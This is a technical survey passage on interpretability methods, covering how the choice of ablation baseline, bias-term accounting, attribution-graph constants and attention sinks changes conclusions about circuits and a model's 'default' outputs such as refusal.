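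In interpretability research, a circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on some task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated such tests on published circuits while varying details such as whether to overwrite a component's whole output or only what a particular later component receives from it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

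Miller and colleagues' main example is the circuit for the indirect-object task. The usual score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name in the ablated model, divided by the same difference in the full model. The circuit's discoverers used mean ablation and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and that ablating single connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. The test that best matched the circuit as originally described had a median well over 100%, so the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. If the difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and 2 and 3 in the ablated model, dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging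 the two ratios gives 175%.

The clearest case is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights come from a program rather than from training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head, and the model uses it only for each token's position in the text. Positions are the same for every input, so a resampled value still contains the right ones. Resample ablation therefore has no effect, and the connection seems to play no part in the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions and the model fails, which makes the same connection seem essential.

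Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", which earlier researchers had overlooked. Those researchers had tested three algorithms that search for circuits by resampling, compared the results with a "true" circuit defined by zero ablation, and concluded that all three made mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling as well, and made all three algorithms ablate connections, each algorithm recovered it perfectly.

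The chat format has the same role in the extended toy circuit r = 3A − 5K, where A is 1 if the text is a chat. If every prompt in D is a chat, the mean of A and every resampled value are 1, so mean and resample ablation change nothing. Zero ablation gives r = −5K, which is never above 0, so the model never refuses. If only one prompt in five is a chat, the mean of A is 0.2. Mean ablation then gives r = 0.6 for an unknown name, and the model refuses every time. With resample ablation, it refuses an unknown name in one run out of five.

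The choice of replacement also affects the score a model gets when it fails completely. In another circuit that Miller and colleagues examined, the model names a famous player's sport, and its answer is whichever of three sports has the highest logit. Mean ablation can reduce accuracy to chance, 33%, while resampling can reduce it to 0% because a value from another prompt favours a particular wrong sport. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares methods for ranking a model's components by importance, had to correct one of its scores for a similar reason. The score's floor was about 0.5 under zero ablation and 0 when values came from another input. Some gradient-based methods that did well with values from another input did much worse with zeros.

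The choice of ablation baseline can also change conclusions about where a model stores facts. One common technique hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the original values of a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. Researchers usually hide the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings, but Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead, in GPT-2 XL. With the constant, restoring one group of five attention layers brought back 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no such group brought back more than 20.2%, and many layers seemed to contribute a little.

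A small experiment from May 2026 on Gemma 2 2B shows the problem in a single feature and a single head. It concerns induction, in which a model continues "A B … A" with "B". The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, found a feature that is active on the second occurrence of a repeated phrase, and ablated the layer's heads one by one to see which of them drives it. Head 3 stood out under zero ablation, which cut the feature's activation by 57%. Mean ablation of the same head raised the activation by 7%, and the experimenter abandoned a half-written account of a circuit with one head and one feature.

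The experimenter's explanation is that no head output exactly zero during training, so setting one to zero had unpredictable effects. The data also fit another explanation, in which head 3 may matter for the feature after all. The mean came from the same 2,000 artificial sequences as the test, and all of them contain a repetition. If head 3 does much the same thing whenever a phrase repeats, the mean preserves it, and mean ablation removes only the differences between repetitions. Resampling from ordinary text would help to decide between the two explanations, but the experiment did not include any resampling. It also covers only one layer of one model, and the reported effect sizes come from a single run. The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference for head 6, where both methods reduced a different feature by about 30%.

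### Findings that did not

The choice of replacement value often makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At the level of heads and MLP layers, the same components recurred across examples of a task, but the circuits were not task-specific, since ablating one task's circuit hurt another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. Li and Subramani had used zero ablation, which they call arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state, so they repeated the main experiments with means taken from altered versions of the prompts.

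The conclusions held, as the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 across 180 pairs of tasks and circuits. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to select the neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement for the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Setting these heads to zero reduced performance by 40.6%, and setting them to their means reduced it by 36.3%, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

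The split into m and d(x) suggests that zero and mean ablation should agree when a component's average output is close to zero, because they are then nearly the same operation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods directly by ablating the units that respond most to grammatical errors in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were close to zero, and the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero. Much of the classic work on ablation, including the work on the indirect-object circuit, uses GPT-2.

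A typical sparse feature is inactive on most text, so its mean is close to zero, and zero and mean ablation have nearly the same effect. But if Lindsey and colleagues are right, the "can't answer" features in the Haiku study are active in every chat unless something suppresses them. Their mean over chats would then be well above zero, and setting them to zero would be a very different intervention from setting them to that mean. The two methods should therefore differ most for features that are on by default.

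Li and Subramani measured how far accuracy falls and compared one circuit with another, so an error that affects all circuits equally would cancel out. A claim about a default concerns which output appears after the ablation, and a fall in accuracy does not identify that output. In the toy circuit, all five methods show that K matters, but they disagree about whether the model without K refuses or answers.

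Ablations that agree can also share a flaw, because any sufficiently large change to a component may do damage. To control for this, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares the effect of an ablation with that of a change of the same size, at the same place, that is unrelated to removing the component. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence about the component. Language-model studies would benefit from this control, particularly when they favor ablations that give stronger results. *Thinking Sparks!*, for example, kept zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to separate important groups of heads from unimportant ones. It treats a large effect only as evidence that removing those heads completely harms the model.

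### Removing a direction

Many concepts do not have a component of their own and show up as a direction in the residual stream. Let u be a vector of length one that points in this direction. The activation x then extends u·x units along it, and the simplest way to remove the concept is to subtract this part:

x − (u·x)u

Afterwards, every activation has the value 0 along u. One can also measure from the average activation μ:

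x − (u·(x − μ))u

Every activation now has the same value along the direction, u·μ, which is the average over the dataset. The two formulas correspond to zero and mean ablation.

Projecting to zero and projecting to the mean can have opposite effects on a model's behavior. In an invented example, the value along an "unknown name" direction is 6 for unfamiliar names and 2 for familiar ones, D contains equally many of both, and a later layer triggers a refusal when the value is above 3. Projecting to zero gives every name the value 0, so the model never refuses, while projecting to the mean gives every name the value 4, so it always refuses. Both operations remove all the information in this direction about whether a name is familiar.

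*LEACE* (2023) proves a formal version of this observation. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) edits activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them. It considers edits of the form Px + b, where x is the activation, P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Whether the edit removes the concept depends only on P, since adding the same vector to every activation cannot help to tell them apart. Choosing b therefore requires some criterion other than removing information.

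The requirement that LEACE uses is to change the activations as little as possible. The average squared change is the sum of a part that depends only on P and a part that grows with the distance by which the edit moves the average activation. The best edit therefore leaves the average where it was, which means

b = μ − Pμ

The complete formula is

x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

The formula subtracts the mean from x, rescales the data with a matrix W so that they vary equally in all directions, uses the projection Q to keep only the part correlated with the concept, undoes the scaling with W⁺, and subtracts the result from x. In the toy circuit, where the concept is whether the name is known, applying this to K replaces K with its average and so reproduces the row for mean ablation.

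*MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simple projection to zero is also the smallest edit if the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations need not satisfy either condition.

Ferrando and colleagues stopped every matrix in Gemma 2 2B from writing along the "unknown" direction, which projected the value along it to zero, and refusals fell sharply. This is good evidence that the model refuses less when that value is zero, but it doesn't show whether the model would also refuse less with the value held at its average. In the invented example, the answers for zero and for the average are opposite.

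### Choosing one value or many

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value should depend on the research question. A researcher who wants to explain why GPT-2 predicts a name at all should use zero ablation, which also removes what all the prompts have in common. Mean ablation over similar prompts is better for a researcher who takes it for granted that a name comes next and wants to explain the choice between two names. The same advice applies to refusals. A researcher has to remove what all chats share to study why a chat leads to refusals when plain text does not, but should leave it in place to study how the model decides within a chat. Under this view, two studies that find different defaults may both be right, provided the researchers in each report what they put in the component's place and which dataset the value came from.

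Li and Janson want a single standard. The optimal constant shows, by definition, how well the model could have performed without a component, and it also has practical advantages. On the indirect-object task, they searched for circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. Replacing everything else with optimal constants gave 62% lower loss than using means and 88% lower loss than using resampled values. The circuit that earlier researchers had assembled by hand also looks much better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the hand-made one, but under optimal ablation the improvement at equal size was only 29%.

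Optimal ablation, however, tends to produce a default that summarizes what the model usually did on the chosen prompts, because it selects the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. In the toy circuit, the refusal probability after ablation is exactly the average refusal probability before it. The third meaning of default (the output after a removal) then becomes the same as the first (the most frequent output). Mean ablation has this tendency too, though less exactly. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared distance.

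A model can also acquire a neutral value through training. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen components to zero at each training step, and the later layers learn to work without them. Li and Janson note that in such a model, zero does indicate that a component has no information to pass on. But researchers cannot add dropout afterwards without changing the model they want to understand, and dropout encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes the network harder to explain.

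An ablation test can also require a claim to hold for many replacement values rather than one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a model's weights. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. For every token, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, which can be any number from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. The model's output should be nearly the same for every combination of masks.

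This is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose that one part adds 4 to a score and another subtracts 4. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, which would suggest that neither matters, but removing either one alone changes it by 4. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues train with random masks and with adversarial masks, which are optimized by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

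Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. An average token needed 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use. Random masks raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The result was less robust against the adversary. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 with 20 steps of search but 25.3 with 160 steps, at which point the masked model's predictions had little to do with the original's. They consider complete robustness unnecessary and perhaps undesirable, which leaves open how many steps of search a good explanation should withstand.

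The toy circuit shows what such a claim would look like for a refusal, judging only by whether the model refuses. For a known name, multiplying the constant 3 by a mask n between 0 and 1 gives r = 3n − 5, which is always negative, so the model answers with or without the constant. Multiplying the recognition term by a mask m instead gives r = 3 − 5m, and the model refuses once m falls below 0.6. For an unknown name, the recognition term is already zero, so r = 3n and the model refuses until n reaches 0. Answering for a known name therefore requires the recognition term, and refusing for an unknown name requires the constant. Both requirements hold for the 30% list and the 80% list.

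These masks don't depend on the dataset, but they can only shrink a contribution towards zero, so zero is still the endpoint of every range. For an unknown name, K is already 0, so no mask can change it. Resampling K from a question about Michael Jordan would set it to 1 and turn the refusal into an answer, but masking can't test that case.

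## Bias terms and the part of the output credited to constants

A researcher who ablates part of a network has to choose a replacement value. Bias terms seem to avoid that choice, because training has already set them. In the toy circuit r = 3 − 5K, the 3 is present whether or not the model recognises the name, so one might call refusal the default and recognition a departure from it. To find a default this way in a real network, a researcher has to separate the constants' contribution to an output from the input's, after many layers have mixed the two.

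### An exact split for ReLU networks

In a linear model, f(x) = wx + b, the two shares are already separate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of any ReLU network has the same form:

f(x) = G·x + H·b

Here x is the list of inputs and b is the list of all the biases in the network. G and H are lists of derivatives, which give the rates at which the output changes with each input and each bias, respectively.

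The proof starts with a network that has no biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number k multiplies every weighted sum by k, and since ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), the factor passes through every layer. So f(kx) = k·f(x), and differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives G·x = f(x), which credits the whole output to the input. The same argument covers biases if we treat them as weights on extra inputs that always equal one, as Elhage and colleagues do for transformers. These extra inputs contribute H·b.

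A small invented network with two ReLU units shows what the formula does. Let x measure how familiar a name is, and let the refusal score be

r = 1 + 2A − 3B, where A = ReLU(2 − x) and B = ReLU(x − 1)

The biases are 1, 2 and −1.

| x | A | B | r | Input part | Bias part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −7.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −9 | 4 |

At x = 1.5, both units are on. The output bias contributes 1, the bias of A contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the bias of B contributes −3 × −1 = 3, so the bias part of the output is 8. At x = 0.5, unit B is off, so its bias has no effect on the output and the bias part falls to 5. At x = 3, unit A is off, and the bias part is 4.

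The three biases never change, but the input determines which units are on and therefore which biases reach the output. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the bias part stays constant only within a region of inputs that switch on the same units. In this example, the bias part is positive in every row, including the last, where the model answers.

The graph of r against x is a bent line. The bias part at a given x is the height at which the straight piece containing that x would meet x = 0 if extended. For x = 1.5 that height is 8, although the network's actual output at x = 0 is 5. The bias part is therefore an extrapolation to zero input, and it need not match the network's actual output there.

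The bias part also depends on where the network is split. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) extends the formula to hidden layers, so that the output equals the part due to one layer's activity plus the part due to all biases after that layer. In the example, a split at the hidden layer leaves only the output bias as a constant, so the bias part is 1 in every row. Each layer of a deep network gives another exact split, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

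Srinivas and Fleuret see the bias part as a way to avoid reference inputs. They discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so their split assigns the whole output of 1 to the output bias. Methods that compare the input with a baseline of x = 0, where the output is 0, assign all of it to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret object that this result depends on the chosen baseline, but theirs depends on the slope at x = 2. Both methods account exactly for the output, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether 1 is the function's default.

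They also prove that a list with one number per input can't always recover the output if the list depends only on the current region. Within a region, a function of D inputs has D slopes and one constant, so something outside the list has to hold the constant. Ignoring the constant can be misleading. If the toy circuit had a 6 in place of the 3, it would refuse even for Michael Jordan (6 − 5 = 1), yet the slope would still be −5.

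### Constants without bias parameters

Most current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and for these the split leaves a remainder. If σ is the function and s its slope at the current value z, then

σ(z) = s·z + c

where c is whatever the first term fails to cover. Srinivas and Fleuret call c an implicit bias. For ReLU it is zero. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in BERT and GPT-2, has the value 0.84 and the slope 1.08 at z = 1, so c = −0.24. At z = 3, c is only −0.04. A network without a single bias parameter can therefore have a bias part, and a variable one. A reviewer whose report NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper considered implicit biases its new idea, since earlier work had already treated ordinary biases as inputs.

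Normalisation layers also introduce biases. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts an average recorded during training and divides by a recorded spread. If the average is 4 and the spread is 2, it turns z into (z − 4)/2 = 0.5z − 2, and the −2 acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Transformers instead divide the current vector by its size, and the split between input and bias depends on whether we treat that size as a constant. Take the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. Dividing by the length gives 0.6 as the first entry. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the slopes of that entry are 0.2 and 0, and the input part is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the whole value. If we let the length vary with the vector, as it does in the model, the slopes are 0.128 and −0.096. The input part is then 3 × 0.128 − 4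 × 0.096 = 0, and all of the 0.6 becomes an implicit bias. The same happens for any vector, because scaling it up or down leaves the normalised result unchanged.

The choice of derivatives can therefore change whether an entire output is credited to the input or to constants. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with suitable parts of the computation held fixed. Multiplying the matrix of derivatives by the input then reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, leaving almost nothing to credit to constants. The ordinary derivatives did not reproduce the output. But the fixed values came from the prompt, and the matrix holds for that prompt only.

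### Image classifiers with and without biases

In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) tested how much the bias part matters in image classifiers. They wrote a trained network's output for each picture as wx + b, where w and b both depend on the picture, and then classified the pictures using only one of the two terms. The table gives their reported accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Full network | Input part only | Bias part only | Trained without biases |
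|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

The bias part of the output, b, is a poor candidate for what the network would output without information about the picture, because b evidently contains a lot of that information in the form of which units are on. If b were the same for every picture, it would always select the same class and be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. Its actual accuracy is many times higher.

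Wang and colleagues also devised a method that passes the bias part back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. They tried three rules for dividing it. Under each, the pixels' shares add up exactly to b, so none of it is credited to the constants themselves. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat methods of this type as one of four families of gradient-based explanation.

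The last column of the table suggests that networks can learn to do without biases, and larger experiments support this. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three standard classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Without biases, the share of pictures with the right class among the top five guesses fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the networks learn some kind of averaging that replaces the missing biases.

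In a ReLU network without biases, f(kx) = k·f(x) for any k ≥ 0, so lowering a picture's contrast by multiplying all its pixels by 0.3 shrinks every class score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. AlexNet without biases kept its accuracy under such changes, while the ordinary version lost much of it. At k = 0 every score is zero and all classes are equally likely, which Hesse and colleagues list as a possible drawback. Such a classifier therefore has no default class relative to an input of all zeros.

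Deleting biases from a trained network is much more damaging than training without them. Grabska-Barwińska set the biases of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers to zero. Most of those with batch normalisation stopped working, while among the six without it only CaffeNet lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. These deletions alone overstate how much the modern networks need biases. When Grabska-Barwińska gradually shrank the biases of two networks to zero and trained the networks further to match their original outputs, VGG-16 recovered its accuracy completely and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it.

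The two versions of ResNet-50 also divide their scores very differently. For a picture of a gazelle, the original gave the gazelle class a score of 18.3, but the part due to activity was negative at many layers, and the biases made up the difference. In the retrained network, the score was 20.2, and activity accounted for all of it at every layer. If the default is the bias part, the original network has a strong default towards "gazelle" on this picture and the retrained one has none. Because the two networks behave almost the same, this definition describes how they are built and gives little information about what either would do unless something intervened.

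### Word frequency in the output layer

The objection that the input decides which biases count does not apply to the last step of a language model, because no later units can switch a constant off. In GPT-2, the final normalisation adds a learned vector β, and the model then multiplies the result by its token embedding matrix. Each token's logit therefore includes the dot product of β with that token's embedding, which is the same on every prompt.

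Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this addition mostly favours common words. In the smallest GPT-2, the rank correlation between the addition and word frequency was 0.78. They also removed β and ran GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier model that fills in hidden words, on 5,000 texts. They averaged each model's predictions over all positions and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the word frequencies in its training data.

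| Model | With β | Without β |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With β set to zero, GPT-2 small predicts rare words too often and common words too rarely. Relative to that baseline, β shifts the model's predictions towards common words on every prompt, which makes it the clearest case of a default stored in a constant. Only zero ablation can reveal this default, because mean and resample ablation leave constants unchanged.

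The two largest models favor frequent words just as much, but removing β hardly changes this, so their weights must produce the tendency in some other way. BERT has a separate bias for each word in the vocabulary, which is a more obvious place to store word frequencies, yet removing those biases raised the divergence in BERT base only from 0.20 to 0.23. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a component's role depends on factors such as the model's size and architecture. Inspecting the constants alone would therefore suggest that GPT-2 small has a frequency default and GPT-2 XL has almost none, although their average predictions are equally close to the corpus word frequencies.

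Scaling β down during text generation gave similar results. Setting β to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts human-written text) from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. Training can also change this default. After Kobayashi and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between β's effect and the word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

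An output-layer constant like β can't fully explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default in a chat. The constant might raise the logit of "I", the first word of Haiku's apology, but it would raise it equally in plain text, where Haiku guesses instead.

Models without bias terms, such as Llama, can still get the effect of a bias from anything that is the same in every prompt, including the first token, which often serves as an attention sink. Which parts of the input count as constant then depends on the set of prompts, as with the chat format in the extended toy circuit.

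### Moving the zero point

Even with a fixed set of prompts and a single formula, the size of the constant depends on where a variable's scale begins. For any number z, the toy circuit r = 3 − 5K is the same as

r = (3 − 5z) − 5(K − z)

The new variable K − z measures recognition from z instead of from 0, and the term in the first brackets is the new constant. Every row of the table gives r = −2 for a known name and r = 3 for an unknown one.

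| Zero point z | Constant | Recognition's share, known name | Recognition's share, unknown name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an unknown name) | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.3 (mean if 30% are known) | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 (mean if 80% are known) | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 (a known name) | −2 | 0 | 5 |

The constant can take any value, and it is zero when z = 0.6. It always equals the circuit's output when K = z, so 1.5 and −1 are also the results of mean ablation on the two lists of names. Choosing a zero point for a variable is therefore the same decision as choosing a replacement value for an ablation.

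One might object that a ReLU unit has a natural zero, because at zero it is off and contributes nothing. That is true of the unit, but a network can use different units to represent the same quantity. Grabska-Barwińska makes this point with the identity function, which simply returns its input. For x between 0 and 10, both of these formulas return x:

ReLU(x) and 10 − ReLU(10 − x)

At x = 4, the unit in the first formula contributes 4 and the constant is 0. In the second, the unit contributes −6 and the constant is 10. Both networks give the same output for every input in that range, but the unit seems to excite an output that is otherwise 0 in the first network and inhibit an output that is otherwise 10 in the second.

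Training determines which version a network contains, so a researcher can discover that a particular unit inhibits rather than excites. It is doubtful that this fact about the mechanism is also a fact about the behavior, since further training could replace one version with the other without changing any output in the range.

### Constants in transcoders and attribution graphs

In the attribution graphs behind the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, each edge a × w is an activation multiplied by a derivative, like a term of G·x, with attention weights and normalisation held fixed. A constant can be overlooked in several places in a transcoder.

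*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that draws such graphs. Its general equations include both constants of the basic transcoder: c in the encoder, which computes the features, and d in the decoder, which rebuilds the layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues write their cross-layer transcoder without either. Their only constant is each feature's activation threshold, which no edge in the graph represents. Their activation function, JumpReLU, returns its input unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. With a total input of 6 and a threshold of 1, the feature's activation is 6, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −1 would give 5.

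Ameisen and colleagues compute each error term on the prompt under study and add it back as a constant. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so in the graph they look like fixed properties of the network, although they would differ on another prompt.

Suppose that an MLP layer adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature on every prompt. Graphs of this same language model could treat the addition differently, depending on the transcoder. If the transcoder reproduces the addition in its decoder bias, a graph without bias nodes will not show it. If the transcoder reproduces it with a feature that is always active, the graph will show an edge of 4 from that feature, and a researcher might report that the feature keeps refusal switched on. If the transcoder misses the addition, the 4 will appear as an edge from an error node.

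Training probably favours using the decoder bias where there is one, because the penalty for active features does not apply to it. But the bias can only represent what is common to all the training text. Ameisen and colleagues trained the Haiku transcoder on a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data, so the effect of the chat format varied across examples and had to be represented by features. If a transcoder with a decoder bias were trained only on chats, the bias might absorb that effect. The edges from chat-format features to "can't answer", which are the basis for the words "by default", could then be weaker or missing, even though the model itself would be the same.

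Hanna and colleagues' description of the software lists inputs, features, errors and logits as the nodes of a graph, with no node for constants. They define an error as the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. The reconstruction includes the decoder bias, so that bias belongs to neither the errors nor the features. If a feature receives 6 from other features, 1 from an error node, 2 from earlier decoder biases and −1 from its own encoder bias, its total input is 8, but the visible edges add up to 7. Ameisen and colleagues state that a feature's total input is the sum of its edges. This holds for their equations, which have no such biases, but an extra term is needed if the dictionary has them or if the model has biases in its attention or normalisation layers.

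Other versions of the method use different sets of nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists only token embeddings, active features and logits, which leaves out the errors as well. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, by contrast adds a "truncation-error" node. When a feature is too minor to trace further back, its contribution moves to this node instead of being dropped, so the contributions still add up, apart from those below a small threshold. A graph could likewise give every bias its own node, because a bias vector's contribution is its product with the relevant derivatives.

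Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from an MLP layer's input to its output. In a joint account of replications by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other contributors explain that the usual measure of reconstruction counts everything this path carries. The score for a whole graph counts only what the path carries from earlier features, not from earlier errors. In GPT-2, the skip path improved reconstruction but not the graph score. The contributors also report that error nodes are often so prevalent that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

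A mistake in the software can easily shift such shares. According to release notes from Decode Research, which now maintains circuit-tracer, earlier versions left out the skip path when computing the errors of skip transcoders, which made the error nodes and their outgoing edges too large. Version 0.3.1 corrected this, and part of what the graphs had shown as unexplained and constant was now credited to the input, although the language models under study had not changed.

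For the "can't answer" features in Haiku, one could check for a missing constant by adding up all the edges into each feature on a chat prompt and comparing the sum with that feature's actual total input. If they match, no constant is missing, and the remaining step is to measure how much of the sum comes from error nodes.

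## Attention sinks as a substitute for a resting state

At many points in a text, an attention head has nothing useful to add. It can't switch off, because its attention weights have to sum to one, but it can come close by putting most of its weight on a token that contributes very little. In most trained transformers this is the first token of the text, and researchers call it an attention sink. A head doing this is probably the closest thing an ordinary transformer has to a resting state.

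### An idle setting for softmax

In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update the current token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, which gives each of them a score s. Softmax turns the scores into weights,

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sᵢ))

where exp(s) is e to the power of s, and the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

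Suppose the text so far consists of a sink with a score of 4 and four ordinary tokens with a score of 0 each. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the sink gets 54.6/58.6, or about 93% of the weight, and each ordinary token gets 1.7%. If we treat the values as single numbers, 0 for the sink and 1 for each ordinary token, the head's output is 0.07. Without the sink, each ordinary token would get 25% and the output would be 1.

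The head can still respond when something relevant appears. If one of the ordinary tokens scored 8 instead of 0, it would get 98% of the weight and the sink less than 2%. The sink's score therefore works like a threshold that other tokens have to exceed. This threshold has to rise as the text gets longer. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens, a sink with a score of 4 gets only 5% of the weight and would need a score of about 9.5 to get 93%.

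Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The beginning token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Barbero and colleagues conclude that such heads change the residual stream as little as possible "by default". Default here means what happens unless something opposes it, which for this head is a preceding apostrophe.

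Sinks are common in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave the first token at least 80% of their attention weight on average, as did 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks also occur in BERT and in models that process images.

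### Removing the sink

The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted models to keep working on texts of unlimited length. One way to save memory is to store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, storing the latest 1,024, perplexity was 5,158. Storing the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. What the first four tokens meant hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when the researchers replaced them with line breaks.

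The softmax example suggests why the damage is so large. Deleting the sink multiplies the weight of every other token by almost fifteen, and the head's output rises from 0.07 to 1. A head that was contributing almost nothing now adds an average of the remaining tokens. Not every model depends on its sink this much. Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 12.1 with the first tokens and 17.9 without them.

Xiao and colleagues think that the first token becomes the sink because all later tokens can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues showed with small models of about 120 million parameters that training also affects which token a model relies on. When every training text began with the same special token, removing that token after training cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed first token formed a sink on whichever token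 came first. Leaving out the special token hardly changed their loss, although in one version the share of heads with a sink fell from 83% to 50%.

### Why training produces sinks

Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this down by keeping many heads inactive. When they changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread to other positions much more if they had removed the beginning token. Their account also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, and among their small models, those trained on only 128 tokens at a time had practically none. Sinks also get stronger with size across the three Llama 3.1 models, which fits the account, though these models differ in both depth and number of heads.

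In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed account of how sinks form. They trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial language in which most characters are drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous character. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the model has to copy the character that preceded the trigger. The MLP layer learned the fixed probabilities, and the attention head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attends to the character it should copy. It attends to the start token at all other characters, where copying would make the prediction worse.

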